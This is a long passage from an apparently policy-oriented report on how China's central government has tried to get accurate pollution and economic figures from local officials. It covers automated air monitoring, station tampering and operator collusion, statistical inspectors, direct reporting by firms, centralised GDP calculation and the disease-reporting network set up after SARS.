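Cities could also choose when to automate, as long as they met the deadline. Half of the first wave and 14% of the second automated early, and an official who wanted to hide false readings might have picked a month when pollution was falling anyway. This would make the measured jump too small. Among the 84 cities that waited for the deadline, the jump was 57 µg/m³, much larger than the average for all cities.

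Sulphur dioxide and nitrogen dioxide allow the same kind of test as the measles vaccine did for GAVI's payments. PM10 determined the old index more than 90% of the time, so officials gained little from faking the gas readings. Sulphur dioxide showed no clear jump, although the estimate is imprecise. Nitrogen dioxide rose by 3 parts per billion. The working paper gives this as 6%, but it would be about 14% of the averages the paper reports, which are around 21 parts per billion. PM10 rose much more than that, so falsification remains the best explanation for most of its jump. Something else, perhaps the stricter rule, may have raised all the readings a little.

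### Were the new readings true?

The jump in reported pollution after automation shows that the old figures were too low, but the new ones could still be wrong. From 2001 to 2010, suspiciously many Chinese readings fell just inside the Blue Sky limit. Greenstone and colleagues tested seven thresholds in the new index after automation and found no such bunching at any of them, which is one sign that the new figures are accurate.

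Stoerk (2015), in *Statistical corruption in Beijing's air quality data has likely ended in 2012*, reached a similar conclusion for the capital by checking first digits against Benford's law. The city's figures fitted the law poorly until the end of 2012 and closely afterwards. The embassy's figures fitted equally well throughout, so the improvement probably came from a change in the city's reporting rather than in the weather. But the official series that Stoerk used ends on 18 March 2013, which leaves only 11 weeks of data after the change. Stoerk also acknowledges that the method would miss a shift in all the readings together.

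Stoerk's finding can be consistent with the small effect of automation at the Beijing station, because moving a day's index from 105 to 99 creates an extra Blue Sky Day but hardly affects the yearly average. Beijing's officials may have made many small changes near the limit, while those in Shijiazhuang and Zhuzhou understated pollution all year round.

There is also evidence that some misreporting continued. Turiel and Kaufmann (2021) compared hourly PM2.5 readings from government stations with those from US diplomatic buildings in five large cities from January 2015 to June 2017. They concluded that the government stations still under-reported in some of the dirtiest hours. The monitors stood in different places, which could explain part of the gap. But officials who cannot edit a reading can still tamper with the instrument. China made such tampering a crime in December 2016 after a string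 of scandals, according to Caixin's *Nation Criminalizes Tampering with Air Pollution Data* (2016).

Any remaining tampering has not kept bad news out of the data. *A decade of China's air quality monitoring data* (Silver, Reddington and colleagues, 2025) shows from the network's own readings that ozone rose during the 2010s while fine particles fell. Officials with full control of the figures would have had little reason to let the rise in ozone appear.

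### Which cities had hidden the most

Greenstone and colleagues also estimated the jump for each city. They could do this reliably for only 74 cities, because the other 49 had stopped reporting PM10 for more than two months before they automated. More than 70% of the 74 estimates were positive, and 33 were large enough to be statistically significant, compared with about two expected by chance. The jump exceeded 75 µg/m³ in 12 cities. Some of the remaining 41 cities may also have misreported, since some of their estimates were too imprecise to show a moderate jump.

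Sources report different averages from this study. The published abstract gives a rise of 35%, which pools the stations in all 123 cities. The American Economic Association's summary of the published article, *Automating air pollution monitoring* (2022), gives 28.2 µg/m³, or roughly 30%, which is the average of the city-by-city estimates. The working paper gives 28.9 µg/m³ for that average, a difference small enough to be a minor revision. It also gives an average of 17.1 µg/m³ that puts more weight on the more precise city estimates. All of these figures are increases, but the typical city may have hidden less pollution than the headline figure suggests.

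Poorer and more polluted cities were more likely to hide pollution. A city one standard deviation richer than average was 12 percentage points less likely to show a significant jump, and a city one standard deviation more polluted was 18 points more likely to show one. This fits the exaggeration model, because more polluted cities had more to gain from lying. The share of a city's officials convicted of corruption was not clearly related to hiding pollution, so a campaign against bribery might not have caught these cities. These are correlations, and each explains only a small part of the differences between cities.

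To rank cities by their true pollution before automation, the economists had to estimate it, and this was the study's only use of AI. They trained a neural network, a form of machine learning, on readings from after automation to estimate PM10 from satellite measurements of haze, weather, place and month. They then applied it to earlier months. On readings left out of the training, it accounted for 81% of the variation, compared with 59% for a more conventional statistical formula. Its estimates for the earlier period were on average 29% higher than the official figures.

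### What the public did with the readings

The new readings also reached the public. On Baidu, China's largest search engine, searches for anti-haze face masks roughly tripled immediately after automation, and searches for air filters rose by 17% to 20%. Such searches predict purchases well.

People may have reacted to the corrected figures or simply to the publicity around them. Greenstone and colleagues say they cannot separate the two effects, but their results suggest that publicity caused much of the reaction. Searches for masks more than doubled even in cities where the researchers had found no sign of hidden pollution. The increase was larger in cities that had hidden pollution, as one would expect if the correction mattered too.

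*From Fog to Smog* (Barwick, Li and colleagues, 2024) finds that after the programme began, people avoided going out in polluted air and spent more on protective products, and fewer of them died from pollution as a result. It conservatively estimates the health benefits at about ten times the programme's costs or more. These benefits depended on telling the public about pollution as well as correcting officials' figures, so a central government that kept accurate readings to itself would have lost most of them.

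### Why air pollution was a favourable case

An instrument can measure PM10 without anyone supplying figures or deciding what counts as a particle, whereas a statistician has to decide what counts as output. Air also mixes, so two stations a few kilometres apart should give similar readings, and a large difference is a reason to investigate. Growth figures are harder to check this way because two neighbouring counties can honestly report very different growth.

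The instruments were cheap by a government's standards. The upgrade was expected to cost a little over 2 billion yuan, or about 1.3 million yuan for each of the roughly 1,500 stations in the three waves. Many of the stations already existed and measured PM10 properly. The weak point was the official who passed the readings to the central government, and a direct connection removes that step.

Without independent measurements from satellites and the US embassy, nobody could have told whether the jump in reported pollution came from better reporting or worse air. Publishing the readings added another check, because residents could compare them with what they saw outside, and a bureau that wanted to suppress a bad figure had to do so in public.

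None of these checks existed for Nanning's land fees. A satellite could not have shown the money going back to the companies, and residents could not see the city's accounts in real time.

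## How do local officials get round a monitor they cannot edit?

Once monitoring stations reported directly to Beijing, city officials could no longer change readings before they arrived, but they could still influence what the instruments recorded. Some tampered with the instruments, many cleaned the air mainly around them, and some seem to have won over the companies that ran the stations. Nearly all the evidence comes from automated air pollution monitoring that used hardly any AI.

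### Tampering with the instrument

The crudest method is to spray water near a station, which makes particles settle. Caixin's *Officials Blasted for Literally Watering Down Bad Air Data* (2018) reports that in one case, officials at a high-tech park in Xinyu, Jiangxi province, received warnings and demerit points, and the driver of the water truck was dismissed. The environment ministry admitted that repeated attempts to interfere with stations showed a lack of effective punishment.

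Officials in Xi'an, a large city in north-west China, went further and blocked the air samplers. According to InforMEA's *Guiding Case No. 104*, a summary of the court's judgment, one of the city's stations moved to the roof of a university building in February 2016. A defendant named Li used the move to get the key and memorise the password to the monitors. Li and others then went in repeatedly and stuffed cotton yarn into the samplers, which obstructed the air flowing to the instrument. Caixin's *Court Papers Reveal How Officials Faked Xi’an Air Pollution Readings* (2018) counts 28 occasions in February and early March.

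Live data made the tampering easier to manage. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026) report in *Strategic Capture of Monitors* that the officials had an app showing their district's current reading and rank. When the readings became suspiciously low, the officials sometimes took the cotton out and put it back later.

But the live readings also exposed the tampering, because they differed from those at neighbouring stations. Between 7 and 10 p.m. on 5 March, PM10 at the station fell by 41%, from 361 to 213, while the average at nearby stations rose from 316 to 361. The next afternoon, PM10 at the station more than doubled within an hour, while readings nearby hardly changed. The national monitoring centre had noticed the low figures in an audit on 5 March. By then, false readings had already been published live, and they later entered a national ranking of 74 cities.

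In June 2017 the court sentenced five people to between 15 and 22 months in prison. It ruled that putting cotton in a sampler counts as disrupting a computer system. One defendant, who had known about the tampering and asked for lower readings, argued that merely going along with it was no crime. That defendant received 19 months. NDTV reported that seven people went to prison over tampering in the city, including the heads of two district environmental branches.

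The convictions did not deter officials in Linfen, a city in Shanxi province. The ministry found that people there tampered with six stations more than 100 times between April 2017 and March 2018 (Hou 2018, *City told to correct problems of false air data*). They blocked the inlets, sprayed the sensors, blew air at the samplers with electric fans and restarted equipment at night. The economist Lin Yang puts the resulting false reduction in pollution readings at 30% to 50% (2026, *Discussion of “Strategic Capture of Monitors”*). A court sentenced five people, including the city's former head of environmental protection, to between six months and two years in prison (Zou 2018, *China to get tough with environmental data manipulation*).

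Comparing neighbouring stations is less useful against a scheme like Linfen's, since several stations in the same city may be wrong at once. But physical tampering is harder than changing a number in an office, because someone has to visit the station, often at night, and may be seen or filmed. Two of the Xi'an defendants had to go back to delete the footage. In the exaggeration model, automation raised both *k*, the difficulty of faking, and *p*, the chance of detection.

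Officials can also stop a monitor from recording on polluted days. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, looked for this in the United States. At a Jersey City monitor that people suspected had been deliberately shut down in 2013, the sampling rate was 33% lower on days with a pollution alert. Among more than 1,300 monitors, they found clusters with similar patterns in 14 metropolitan areas. China requires at least 20 valid hours of data a day, which leaves less room for this.

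### Cleaning the air only near the monitor

Officials can also lower a reading without falsifying it, by cleaning the air around the station. *Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets with Technology-Aided Monitoring* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) found that after automation, pollution near monitors fell by 3.2% compared with areas farther away.

The study divided China into small squares and used satellite-based estimates of PM2.5 for each one from 2008 to 2017. It compared squares within 3 km of a monitor with squares elsewhere, before and after the monitor was automated. The two groups had followed similar trends before automation, so the later gap probably came from something officials did in response to it.

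Cutting pollution only around monitoring stations is gaming, even though the readings are true and people nearby breathe cleaner air. The centre judges a city by the average of its stations, which is supposed to represent the whole city. A circle of 3 km radius around a station covers only about 28 square kilometres, and the national network has about four stations per city. Suppose these circles cover a tenth of a city, and officials cut pollution by 10% inside them and nowhere else. The official average falls by 10%, but the city's true average falls by only 1%. If officials made the cut by moving factories to another part of the city, the true average might not fall at all.

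Local governments were fairly open about targeting pollution near monitors. *Effects of Automated Monitoring on Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a summary for policymakers, describes 121 official documents in which 72 cities set out special measures near monitors, such as limits on coal, dust and traffic. Satellite images of heat sources suggest that industrial activity became 10.1% less likely within 3 km of a monitor, relative to unmonitored areas. Humidity near monitors also rose, as it would if trucks were spraying water there.

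The heat and humidity findings matter because they avoid a weakness in satellite estimates of PM2.5. Researchers estimate PM2.5 from the haze that satellites detect and often use ground monitors to calibrate the estimate, so tampering at a station could lower the satellite figure for that spot too.

The gap was larger in cities that had manipulated their data before automation, which suggests that some officials replaced one form of distortion with another. It was also larger where leaders had better chances of promotion or a pollution target to meet, and in provinces where the public took little part in environmental issues. For cities as a whole, automation's effect on pollution was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. But the effect faded gradually with distance, reaching zero only beyond about 120 km, so officials directed some of their efforts outside the circles.

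The same behaviour is easier to see on rivers, because a water station can detect only pollution from upstream. He, Wang and Zhang found that Chinese officials enforced pollution rules more strictly just upstream of stations than downstream.

The remedy is to measure more places, since officials gain nothing by moving pollution between places that are all monitored. In 2017 the central government introduced a "hot-spot grid", which divides cities into small cells to find the most polluted. Wang, Xu and Gao (2024), in *Rectifying local governments’ strategic environmental enforcement*, credit the grid with a notable fall in pollution across whole cities.

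### Winning over the company that runs the station

Automation changed who received the readings, but city environmental bureaus still operated and maintained the stations. The ministry therefore handed this work to private companies during 2016. It divided the country into 12 lots and awarded two to each of six firms. It usually split a province between two firms so that it could compare neighbouring cities, and it paid the operating costs itself.

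The arrangement still let a city give business to the company that monitored it. The city could not pay the company for that monitoring, but the company also sold monitoring equipment and services, which local governments were free to buy for their own stations.

Fisman and colleagues tested whether cities did this, using 431 contracts that local environmental bureaus signed with the six firms from 2015 to 2018. They compared each city's purchases from its own operator with those from the other five firms, before and after the reform. Among pairs of cities and firms that did business at some point, the chance that the city had a contract with the firm in a given quarter of 2015 was 12.5%. After the reform, the chance rose by 16.6 percentage points more for the city's own operator than for the others. Simpler versions of the calculation give 10.4 points.

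Cities turned towards the particular firm that was monitoring them. The reform happened everywhere at about the same time, but the monitoring firm differed from city to city. A general boom in pollution monitoring or a growing city budget would not explain this pattern, because either would have increased purchases from all six firms.

The rise in contracts also fits officials' career incentives. City party secretaries normally retire at 60 and need three years left to be eligible for promotion. The rise came mainly from cities whose party secretary was 57 or younger at the National People's Congress of March 2018, when many promotions take place. There was no such rise in cities whose secretary was 58 or older and had much less to gain from clean readings.

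Fisman and colleagues found that reported pollution fell by between 3.3% and 5%, depending on the measure, after a city hired its own operator. In slides presented later in 2026, they estimated a fall of about 6% for PM2.5, using a month-by-month comparison. Satellite estimates for the area within 10 km of each station did not change, although they had moved together with reported levels before the contract.

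### Could the contracts be innocent?

Fisman and colleagues argue that cities did not hire their monitors' operators simply because they had got to know the companies. Familiarity should grow gradually, but the contracts jumped as soon as the reform began. It should also have mattered more for firms based far away, which the city was less likely to know already, but distance made no difference. Familiarity also would not explain why reported pollution fell when satellite estimates did not.

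Cities might also have wanted equipment that matched the national stations. The economists found one of the ministry's contracts, and none of the brands it permitted belonged to the six firms. This answers the objection for one operator, and the economists assume that the other five contracts were similar.

Readings did not shift before the contracts were signed, which counts against two other explanations. One is that firms lowered the readings first and received contracts as a reward, which would still be collusion and would make the measured effect too small. The other is that firms kept readings high to press cities into buying, so the later fall was only a return to accurate readings. The estimated fall was even larger when the economists compared these cities with others that signed contracts at the same time with one of the six firms, but not with their own operator.

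Rain normally lowers particle readings, but it lowered them less after a city hired its operator. This could happen if someone was already wetting the air around the station. Water trucks that the city sent out openly could have the same effect, so the result is weak evidence that the operator took part.

The step from contracts to false readings is still the weakest part of the argument. Lin Yang, who also led the study of cleaning near monitors, points out that a city could have moved polluters from beside a station to a few kilometres away. The station would then correctly record cleaner air, while a satellite average over a 10 km radius would stay the same. Fisman and colleagues' slides include a check using haze measured within 5 km, which only partly addresses this objection.

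The satellite estimate of "no change" is also imprecise, with a 95% range from a fall of about 3% to a rise of about 3%. Satellite and ground readings are only loosely correlated, so a real fall of 6% at the station might lower the satellite figure by 2%, which would be too small to distinguish from zero in this study.

Penalties for polluters provide some evidence that does not depend on satellites. After a city hired its operator, factories within 15 km of a station became less likely to receive an air pollution penalty, relative to those 30 to 45 km away. The relative fall was 44%, according to the slides. A city that was cleaning up around its stations should have punished nearby factories more.

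That figure is easy to misread because most of the shift came from stricter enforcement against distant factories, which were typically smaller and less polluting. In the paper, the chance of a penalty in a given quarter rose by 1.8 percentage points for distant factories. For nearby ones it fell by only about 0.4 points, from an average of around 3%, which makes the gap between the two changes 2.2 points. Yang asks why a city with a favourable monitor would punish distant firms, and whether some nearby factories had closed or left.

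The Linfen case shows that officials and operators can collude. One of the six firms ran the city's monitoring stations, and the authorities detained 16 people, including officials and the firm's staff. The firm lost its qualification, paid fines and went on an industry blacklist. Yang notes that the local contracts were inexpensive, so most firms would be risking a valuable national contract for a small one. That makes open fraud less likely. But an operator could also help by not looking closely when a water truck parks outside a station, which would be much harder to prove.

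### Factory monitors and the rules of 2026

Factories have automatic monitors on their smokestacks and wastewater pipes, and companies, more than local officials, are tempted to falsify the readings. Local officials may not mind, since a factory that passes its tests keeps producing. In 2018, Karplus, Zhang and Almond compared smokestack readings from Chinese coal power plants with satellite measurements of sulphur dioxide. The two agreed less well where emission limits were strictest, which is where plants had the most reason to cheat.

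Steelmakers in Tangshan, China's largest steel centre, faked emission data during a city campaign against pollution, according to Sixth Tone's *12 Arrested in Hebei for Fabricating Emission Data*. The provincial environment department said the fraud had "fully exposed" the weaknesses in its supervision.

Inspectors can catch this by checking suspicious readings against video. In a smaller case in 2023, officials in Xuancheng, in Anhui province, followed up a complaint about a textile plant and noticed that its wastewater readings had several times risen above the limit and then suddenly dropped to a legal level. Xuancheng's environmental bureau (2024) says they then replayed the video for those moments and saw workers closing the sampler's intake valve and pouring in tap water and purified water. The readings and the video were more convincing together than either would have been alone.

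China has since made such cameras compulsory at companies' main monitoring points. State Council Decree 820, in force since 1 January 2026, also requires companies to connect them to the regulators. It sets these penalties for false data and interference:

| Who | Conduct | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone | Interfering with a public station | Fine of 20,000 to 200,000 yuan |
| Local officials | Falsifying public data, or hinting that others should | Disciplinary action and public naming |
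| Companies | Falsifying their own readings | Fine of 100,000 to 1 million yuan; closure in serious cases |
| Hired operators | Falsifying readings | Fine of 100,000 to 500,000 yuan; up to 2 million and a ban in serious cases |

The people responsible at an operator also face fines and are banned from the industry for five or ten years, or for life if they committed a crime. The decree forbids officials to retaliate against anyone who refuses to falsify data. Under a separate article, operators must be independent and may not accept work that could create a conflict of interest.

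That article might prohibit the contracts that Fisman and colleagues studied, but the decree does not define a conflict of interest. The effect depends largely on whether regulators apply the article to a firm that both monitors a city and sells to it. Fisman and colleagues suggest that one reason the ministry did not impose such a ban in 2016 is that it might have discouraged firms from bidding for the monitoring work.

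Enforcement still lies largely with environmental departments, many of which belong to local governments, and this is a problem when the mayor wants a lower reading. Satellites help because they can cover a whole city without local cooperation. CGTN (2026) reports that China plans to expand its satellite constellations and use more unmanned monitoring technology by 2030. However, the decree bans "unlawful" publication of environmental quality readings. If officials interpret the ban broadly, it could discourage outsiders from running independent monitors like the US embassy's.

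In July 2026, a five-year monitoring plan called for tighter oversight of companies' own monitoring, according to Enviliance's *China Unveils 15th Five-Year Plan for Ecological Environmental Monitoring*. Fujian's finance department (2026) explains that a new environmental code replaced ten older laws in August, including the Environmental Protection Law, which the Xi'an court had applied.

### Are the readings still truer than before?

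Fisman and colleagues estimate that, among cities with high initial pollution, those that hired their own operator reduced PM2.5 by about 0.56 µg/m³ less between late 2015 and late 2018 than those that did not. Comparing this with earlier research, which found that real-time monitoring reduced PM2.5 by 0.42 to 0.86 µg/m³, they conclude that collusion undid 65% to 130% of the improvement in the affected cities.

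This estimate measures air quality, not the accuracy of the reports. It also compares the loss with the benefit of real-time monitoring, although the paper's introduction presents it as a share of the gains from outsourcing. The loss and the benefit are both under 1 µg/m³, so a small error in either would greatly change the percentage.

A rough calculation suggests that about three quarters of the gain in accuracy from automation survives local interference. Suppose a city's true pollution level is 100. Before automation it might have reported 65, because the jump in reported PM10 equalled 35% of the average reading after automation. With automatic monitors, cleaning around the stations might lower the reading to about 97, and a friendly operator might lower it by another 6%, to 91. The error would shrink from 35 points to 9.

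The calculation mixes PM10 with PM2.5 and assumes that the two effects simply combine. It probably also overstates the gain from automation, because the typical city had probably hidden fewer than 35 points. If it had hidden only 17, the lowest average in the same research, about half of the gain would remain. On the other hand, many cities never bought anything from their operators. Tampering as heavy as Linfen's could cancel the whole gain while it lasted, but nothing suggests that it was common enough to cancel the gain nationally.

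Statistical tests in *Third-party monitoring and environmental data manipulation* (Wang and Ma, 2024) also suggest that manipulation decreased once the central government took more control of monitoring. Yang argues that even imperfect outsourcing makes cheating more expensive, because a city that wants a friendly operator has to pay for a real contract, whereas a bureau could once alter a number for free.

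The remaining errors are harder to blame on anyone. If the true level is 100, a reading of 65 may stand out against independent measurements, but wind or rain could easily explain a reading of 94. Fisman and colleagues could detect the difference only by pooling readings from more than a thousand stations over three years. The ministry could know that some operators were favouring their cities without being able to prove it against any one of them.

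## Can the centre get true economic statistics by going round local governments?

Going round local governments has made China's economic statistics somewhat more accurate, but local officials still find ways to influence them. Since 2009 the centre has used its own inspectors to check counties' figures, made larger firms report directly to a national database and taken over the calculation of provincial GDP. These reforms rely on people, forms and data links and use hardly any AI.

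Economic output is harder to monitor than air pollution because no instrument can measure it. China calculates GDP by adding up the value added in every industry. Suppose a furniture factory buys 60 million yuan of timber, power and other supplies and sells its furniture for 100 million. It has added 40 million yuan to GDP. A meter can record its electricity use and a camera can count its lorries, but the 40 million can be found only in its accounts, which someone has to report. If the factory overstates its sales by just 10% and reports its purchases correctly, its reported value added will be 25% too high.

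### Inspectors who answer to Beijing

Because county leaders control their own statistics bureaus, the National Bureau of Statistics turned to survey teams that it appoints and pays. It had placed these teams in 40% of counties in 2005 to collect data on consumer prices, household income, grain and small firms. In May 2009 it also assigned them to check the county's statistics and report any manipulation directly to the national bureau.

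The 2009 reform also set penalties, from a warning to dismissal, for leaders who falsified statistics, ordered others to do so or retaliated against people who exposed the falsification. Leaders could face punishment even for failing to notice serious distortion, which made it harder for them to blame their statisticians.

These rules applied in every county, but only some counties had a survey team to help enforce them. Nian used this difference to measure the teams' effect, with data from 2005 to 2018. The method, difference-in-differences, compares how much counties with teams changed after 2009 with how much other counties changed. Nian measured exaggeration by comparing each county's reported growth with the growth in its night-time light.

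Exaggeration of growth fell by 0.58 percentage points in counties with survey teams, relative to other counties. That is 5.3% of average reported growth, roughly the difference between reporting 11% and 10.4%. Over ten years, a gap of that size would add up to about 5% of a county's GDP.

The national bureau never published how it chose the counties. If it chose ones where officials were becoming more honest anyway, the result would not show the teams' effect. But Nian found from local histories that most of the teams grew out of rural survey teams set up in 1984, in counties picked at random within each province. An estimate that relies only on this random choice gives a similar result.

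The timing also suggests that the inspections were the cause. The teams of independent statisticians arrived in 2005, but exaggeration followed the same trend in both groups of counties until 2009, when the teams got orders to look for misconduct. The reform did not work by replacing dishonest leaders, since turnover stayed the same and the effect appeared even within individual leaders' time in office.

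The teams achieved less where local institutions were poor and where leaders cared more about promotion. In the exaggeration model, the teams raised *p*, but a high *B* offset part of the effect.

Nian's estimate measures only the teams' additional effect. If the new penalties frightened leaders everywhere into exaggerating less, comparing counties with and without a team would miss that part of the improvement.

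The estimate also doesn't show whether the centre received lower figures. After the reform, governments in counties with teams put more emphasis on attracting business, bank lending grew and more firms opened. If real growth rose as a result, the lights would have brightened and the gap would have narrowed without any change in what the county reported. The figures would still have become more accurate, because real growth would have moved closer to the exaggerated figures.

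Corruption did not change, so the teams seem to have deterred false statistics but not bribery. A good deal of exaggeration probably remained, since the tax data suggest that official figures still overstated national growth in 2016, seven years after the teams began their checks.

### Firms that report straight to Beijing

Survey teams check figures after local officials have produced them. Direct reporting takes the job of collecting the figures away from local officials.

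In 2012 about 700,000 of China's larger firms began entering their data into a national online platform. Before that, local statistics bureaus collected firms' forms, added up the figures and passed the totals to the next tier. Now the national bureau receives each firm's own entry. A county can no longer change a total on its way up, and an inspector who doubts a total can see which firms it came from and visit them. Smaller firms remain outside the platform, and statisticians estimate their output from samples.

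Gao concluded in 2016 that bypassing local governments in this way had made the party-state better at gathering local information. In the long term, Gao expected it to improve the most important data on how local governments perform, though it could not ensure the quality of every type of data.

Whether the centre gets true figures depends largely on who supplies the raw data. A firm has less reason to exaggerate than a mayor, because it is not competing for promotion and high reported sales may attract the tax office's attention. But it may need land, permits or subsidies from the local government. If an official asks for a higher number, the firm may decide that refusing is riskier than reporting a false figure.

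Zhang, Wang and Tang (2025), in *How can governments mitigate statistical data manipulation?*, tested whether direct reporting reduced manipulation of firms' data. They used Benford's law to look for signs of manipulation in individual firms' figures. Because the reform was phased in, they could compare data from those who had already switched with data from those who had not.

Signs of manipulation fell modestly, by about 15% of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the results normally vary). If the results followed a bell curve, a case in the middle would move from the 50th percentile to the 44th.

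The improvement came mainly from private firms. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the reform worked more by involving firms in the reporting than by tightening supervision inside the government. That would help explain why state-owned firms improved less. Their managers often answer to a government, so removing officials from the reporting chain removes less of the officials' influence.

The data could have improved less than the digits suggest, because Benford's law cannot detect uniform padding. If officials used to invent numbers for firms and now ask every firm to add 10% to its real ones, the digits would fit Benford's law more closely, but the county's total could be just as false.

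### Telling firms what to enter

Officials soon learned to influence the figures before firms submitted them. In the platform's early years, the National Bureau of Statistics criticised officials in Hejin, a city in Shanxi province, and Yongchuan, a district of Chongqing, for dictating firms' figures or insisting on approving them first. In the township in Zhongshan, Guangdong, where inspectors found output exaggerated fourfold, officials had made up figures on the firms' behalf.

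In such cases a direct link sends a false figure to Beijing unaltered. It can also make the error harder to correct. Higher tiers used to remove some of the exaggeration from the totals they received, but when a false entry goes straight into the national database, statisticians in Beijing have to find it among entries from hundreds of thousands of firms they know much less about.

The practice continued in 2025. A central notice that Xinhua published in July 2026 reprimanded two cities in Fujian province, Zhangzhou and Nanping. According to the notice, officials in some of their counties and districts put "guidance numbers" in envelopes and delivered them individually. Sending numbers on paper leaves no electronic record. The notice said other officials filled in and submitted firms' data themselves, or produced false approval documents so that fake projects could enter the investment statistics.

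According to the notice, the reported output of larger industrial firms in Changtai, a district of Zhangzhou, for January to May 2026 was wrong by 28.28%, although a national campaign against false statistics was already under way. Some firms had partly stopped production, but officials told them to report at least as much output as a year earlier.

The notice does not explain how the inspectors calculated that percentage. About 72 of every 100 yuan of output that Changtai reported was real if they divided the error by the reported figure, or about 78 if they divided it by the true figure. Either way, the error is very large compared with normal growth. A district growing at 6% a year needs more than four years to increase its output by 28%.

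The Changtai figures almost certainly came through the direct-reporting platform, although the notice does not name it. They cover industrial firms above an official size threshold, which have reported through the platform since 2012. The notice also describes officials pressuring firms, which then submitted false output figures themselves. Beijing chose to publicise Changtai, so it is a poor guide to the average district. But it shows how wrong the figures can be 14 years after the centre began collecting them directly.

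Inspectors uncovered false statistics in Fujian, but the discovery had little effect at first. The national bureau told Zhangzhou and Nanping that it had found falsification in three of their counties and districts. In the first half of 2026, the two cities still rated those three places "excellent" for their performance in 2025. The party's disciplinary regulations had explicitly named statistical falsification as an offence since December 2023, as Zhang points out in the People's Daily commentary on these cases. In the exaggeration model, better detection achieves nothing if the penalty, *F*, is zero, and here the cities rewarded the three places instead of penalising them.

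Officials can also prepare firms for an inspection. Officials in Qing county told online retailers to exaggerate, then produced false bank records for them. Online sales figures for January to August 2026 were wrong by a factor of more than three, according to the November notice that Xinhua published. An inspector who compared a retailer's report only with the retailer's own paperwork might have found that they matched.

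Beijing has responded partly by punishing firms more harshly. Under rules in force since 1 December 2026, authorities publicly list firms guilty of serious statistical dishonesty for one to three years, instead of one. Firms must now wait a year, not six months, before applying to restore their standing, and they stay on the list during an appeal (National Business Daily, 2026, *National Bureau of Statistics Publishes Revised Measures*).

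This gives firms a stronger reason to refuse when an official tells them what number to report. It may also punish some that had little choice. A half-idle factory that depends on county subsidies could reasonably fear the county more than being put on the list, especially if inspectors rarely visit. The threat to firms would work better if the officials who pressure them faced a greater risk than the firms did.

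### Taking the calculation away from local leaders

Accurate reports from firms would not be enough if a local leader's own statisticians could still adjust the final GDP figure. China therefore moved the calculation up a tier of government. Zhejiang, a rich coastal province, was one of the first provinces to stop its cities from calculating their own GDP and to calculate and announce the figures itself. Higher statistical agencies also gained the power to discipline local statisticians directly, so helping a mayor to cheat became riskier for them.

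The National Bureau of Statistics likewise took charge of calculating provincial GDP, starting with the figures for 2019. Provincial statisticians still take part, but the bureau applies one method everywhere. Provinces and cities can still announce ambitious growth targets, but they can no longer calculate for themselves whether they have met them.

Revisions around this time lowered the 2018 GDP figures by nearly 30% for Tianjin, a port city with the rank of a province, and by about a quarter for Jilin, in the north-east. They raised the figure for Yunnan, in the south-west, by over 15%. These changes are weak evidence of how much officials in each province had lied, because the revisions also drew on a new national economic census and corrected honest mistakes. Yunnan's increase shows that the old figures were not all too high.

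From 2018, some provinces and cities also admitted missing their growth targets. That would have been surprising in the years when prefectures' results bunched just above their targets. Tighter control over statistics may have contributed, but the slowing economy also made the targets harder to meet.

The gap between the provinces' combined GDP and the national figure used to give a rough idea of how much the provinces exaggerated. Under unified calculation, the national bureau calculates both figures and makes them agree, so comparing them no longer reveals exaggeration. A province whose firms exaggerate may receive a larger share of a fixed total, at the expense of provinces whose firms report accurately.

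The deeper weakness is that the calculation still depends on what firms report. If Changtai's factories overstate their output, a statistician in Beijing can use the right method and still get a figure that is too high. Beijing could reduce suspicious figures, as it has often done, but it would then be relying on its own estimate instead of direct information from the firms.

### The statistics plan for 2026 to 2030

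China's next round of reform keeps all of these methods. On 16 September 2026 the National Bureau of Statistics (2026) published its *15th Five-Year Plan for Statistical Reform and Development*, which runs to 2030. The bureau intends to consolidate the unified calculation of regional GDP and improve the complete surveys of larger firms, the ones that report directly.

The plan promises to combine big data more closely with sample surveys, but regular sample surveys will keep the main role. The bureau also wants more sources for the GDP accounts and more data from online platforms, including shopping sites. If a shopping site reported a retailer's sales itself, county officials would have to influence both the site and the retailer to distort the figure. A large national company would probably be harder to influence than a small local shop.

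Statisticians could also check firms' reports against administrative records such as tax returns. The plan provides for new rules and a better mechanism for sharing data between government departments. It does not specify which records statisticians would receive or whether they would compare them with individual firms' reports, although such comparisons would do the most to expose false entries.

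Its most specific change to the treatment of firms is to have statisticians record business activity where it takes place and improve how they count companies with branches in several regions. This could limit the double counting of firms' subsidiaries that Nian describes. The subsidiaries' output is real, so a system that checked only for invented sales would miss the double counting.

AI is much less prominent in the plan. Its goals include "substantive progress" on "smart statistics" and a survey system suited to digital and intelligent technology, but its chapters on survey methods, GDP accounting and individual industries do not mention AI by name. The plan relies on more familiar means to deal with dishonest reporting. Xinhua's summary lists more investigations of major cases, action against firms and officials who exaggerate, conceal or refuse to report data, and more publicity about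 those caught.

The bureau's clearest plan for a new way to measure output directly is in farming. It intends to base its survey of grain-growing areas on remote sensing, using images from satellites, aircraft or drones. Some of this work already uses AI. *Guizhou Chapter* (China Information News, 2026), published in the bureau's own newspaper in January 2026, describes a pilot project by the bureau's survey team in Guizhou, a mountainous south-western province. It reports that the team trained a model to recognise crops such as rice, maize and rapeseed in the images and automatically calculate how much land each covered.

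A county official would find it hard to hide an empty field from a satellite, so the tool could make exaggerated planting figures much easier to detect. But the newspaper reported only progress in building it and gave no evidence that it had caught false reports or made the statistics more accurate. A grain harvest also depends on yield per hectare, for which the plan promises only better surveys.

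## What happens when a local person still has to enter or pass on the information?

A digital channel can carry a report to Beijing in seconds, but it helps little if local leaders control the person who has to send it. Three Chinese systems went wrong for this reason: a network for reporting diseases, a service that summarised online complaints, and the health codes that decided who could travel during the Covid-19 pandemic. All three were digital, but none depended much on AI. Firms' direct reporting to the national statistics bureau has a similar weakness, because officials can tell the firms what to enter.

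### A network to prevent another SARS

In 2002 and 2003, SARS killed 349 people in China. Local leaders were slow to share bad news, and disease reports moved up one tier at a time, once a month. A former deputy director of China's disease-control agency says in the South China Morning Post's *Coronavirus* (2020) that the country then spent 730 million yuan on a reporting and early warning system.

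From January 2004, hospitals could enter cases in an online database that China's disease control agency, the China CDC, could read immediately. By the end of 2011, the network covered 98% of medical institutions at county level and above, according to *For Whom the Warning System Tolls* (Liu, 2021). If an area had more than five cases of unexplained pneumonia, the system was supposed to trigger a check automatically, and the China CDC was then supposed to send investigators. The network had helped against bird flu, and in March 2019 the agency's director, Gao Fu, said he was "very confident" that nothing like SARS would happen again.

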